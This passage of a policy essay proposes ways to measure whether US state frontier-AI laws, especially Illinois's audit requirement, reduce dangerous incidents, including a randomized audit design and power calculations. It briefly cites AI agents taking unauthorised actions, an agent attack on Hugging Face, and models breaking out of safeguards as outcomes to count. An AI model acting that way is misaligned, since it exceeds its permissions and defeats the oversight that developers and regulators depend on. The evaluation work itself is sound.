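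A regulator could test whether a law changes what companies do by randomizing the timing of its checks. It can draw lots to decide which duty to examine next at each company, even though it can't exempt some developers from the law. With eight developers and four areas of duty, such as security, testing, incident response and internal use, there would be 32 separate start dates. If practice in an area tends to improve just after its check begins, and not before, a lawsuit or a frightening news story is unlikely to be the reason.

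Another check is to compare against outcomes that the law should not affect. The state laws aim at catastrophic risks, so they should have little effect on how often a coding agent deletes a user's files by mistake. Suppose the hourly rate of unauthorised actions falls by 40% and the hourly rate of accidental deletions falls by 35%. Dividing 0.60 by 0.65 gives 0.92, so the law prevented at most about 8% of the unauthorised actions that would have happened without it. The rest of the fall probably came from better models. The comparison would understate the law's effect if safeguards that companies added because of the law also prevented accidental deletions.

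Researchers can use records that developers don't control to check whether developers' reports are complete. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the summer attack. Hosting and cloud companies could agree to log intrusions by AI agents in a common format, whether or not any developer admitted responsibility. If developers' reports fell by half but the hosts logged as many intrusions as before, developers would probably be noticing or reporting a smaller share of them.

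Researchers can also trace the steps from a legal duty to a change in practice and then to a change in events, which can rule out some explanations. For example, SB 53 required a framework, and in its framework OpenAI promised to assign each model a loss-of-control tier. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI did not assign the tiers, then the tiers can't have prevented any incidents at OpenAI that summer, even if the total number of incidents fell. To confirm that a law worked, researchers would want documents or interviews showing that staff added a particular safeguard because of the law, and logs showing that the safeguard stopped particular incidents. British rail investigators can similarly identify cases where train protection equipment stopped a train short of a junction.

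All of these methods are more convincing if officials publish a forecast first, as the NRC did for its station blackout rule. Illinois has until January 2028 to publish one for its audits.

### A worked design for Illinois's audits

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to pay for an independent audit each year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the company's internal controls. Illinois will also require developers to publish a framework starting the same day as the audit requirement, but California already requires a framework from most of these companies, so the audit is the main new element.

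The hypothesis is that detailed audits make developers keep more of their published commitments, and that this makes dangerous incidents rarer. A forecast might be that the share of commitments kept will rise from 70% to 85%.

The study would compare individual commitments, since there are too few developers to compare. The framework versions that Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each. If eight developers qualify and have 45 each, there will be 360. Researchers should finalize the list before the audits begin and count any commitment that a developer later weakens or deletes as not kept. Otherwise a company could improve its score by dropping its hardest promises. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened, removed or relocated them.

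For the comparison, the Illinois emergency management agency would randomly choose half of each developer's commitments for detailed testing in 2028 and tell the developer which ones. The other half would get an ordinary review that year and detailed testing in 2029. The law does not provide for random selection. The agency can issue guidance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, but it would probably need auditors and developers to cooperate voluntarily.

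At the end of 2028, a separate team would check all 360 commitments without knowing which half each was in. With 180 in each half, the study would have 80% power to detect a rise from 70% to about 83%, so it could comfortably test the forecast. The analysts would compare the halves within each company, so a company that keeps nearly all its commitments would not distort the result.

| Step | Measure | Result that would count against the audits |
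|---|---|---|
| Audit to practice | Share of commitments kept in each half | A gap of less than five percentage points |
| Practice to safeguards | Breakouts by one model under the safeguards of December 2027 and December 2028 | No fall, in a test large enough to detect a 20% fall |
| Safeguards to events | Unauthorised actions per hour of real use, from audited logs | A rise among models with similar test results |

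A gap of under five points would be evidence against the audits because its 95% interval would exclude the forecast 15 points. If developers kept more commitments but the same model broke out just as often, the audits would have improved compliance without making this kind of incident less likely. The last row is the weakest test because one year of real incidents is too little data to detect a moderate change. Researchers should publish that result with its margin of error but not base the verdict on it.

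The lottery would miss improvements that spread to the untested commitments. A company that expects detailed testing of half its commitments may improve on all of them, which would shrink the gap between the tested and untested halves even though the audits worked. Researchers could look for this by comparing the untested half with its record in 2027, but that is an ordinary before-and-after comparison. They would also need to start early, because some of the benefit may already have appeared by late 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Outsiders can check public commitments now, such as OpenAI's risk tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment from the month before SB 53 took effect, gives a baseline for what the frameworks contained.

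Developers that qualify later could provide a second comparison. Their duty starts 90 days after they first count as large, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in 2028 would probably become subject to it around April 2029. With only one or two such companies, this comparison could support the main result but not replace it.

Access to evidence may be the biggest obstacle. Auditors can see unredacted material, but Morrison Foerster says that the public, the agency and the attorney general all receive a redacted report. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", which gives companies a reason to prefer a lenient auditor and heavy redaction. The reviewing team would need its own right to see the evidence. The agency's first public summary of incidents, due in January 2029, can't substitute for that access because it will be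 anonymous and aggregated.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Singer and colleagues describe the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

The arithmetic above strengthens the case for acting early. Anyone who wants a proven fall in incidents before supporting a law is asking for nearly eight years of data, and some government would have to pass the law first. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows the possible harm from delay. Members of Congress had called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical". A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The bill's author believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can check whether it would have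 prevented the attack.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for building rules around demonstrated risks and praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the states as test beds whose results should inform national law. This is a good argument for letting states differ, but they will produce few results if they all copy the same template and nobody collects data from before the laws take effect.

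Legislators could make a rule conditional on evidence by giving it an expiry date, but a poorly chosen condition could end a law that works. Suppose a law prevents 30% of the 40 incidents that would otherwise happen each year, and it expires unless the count in its first two years is significantly lower than in the two years before. The test would have about 54% power, so the law would lapse nearly half the time, even if AI use and the models stayed the same.

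A better condition would use outcomes that respond to a law within a year or two, such as the share of commitments kept and the results of fixed tests. It should also depend on cost. Duties to keep logs and report incidents are fairly cheap, and researchers need the records to evaluate everything else, so there is little reason to delay them. For more expensive duties, such as Illinois's audits, legislators could publish a forecast, fund an independent evaluation and set a date to strengthen, change or repeal the rule based on the result.
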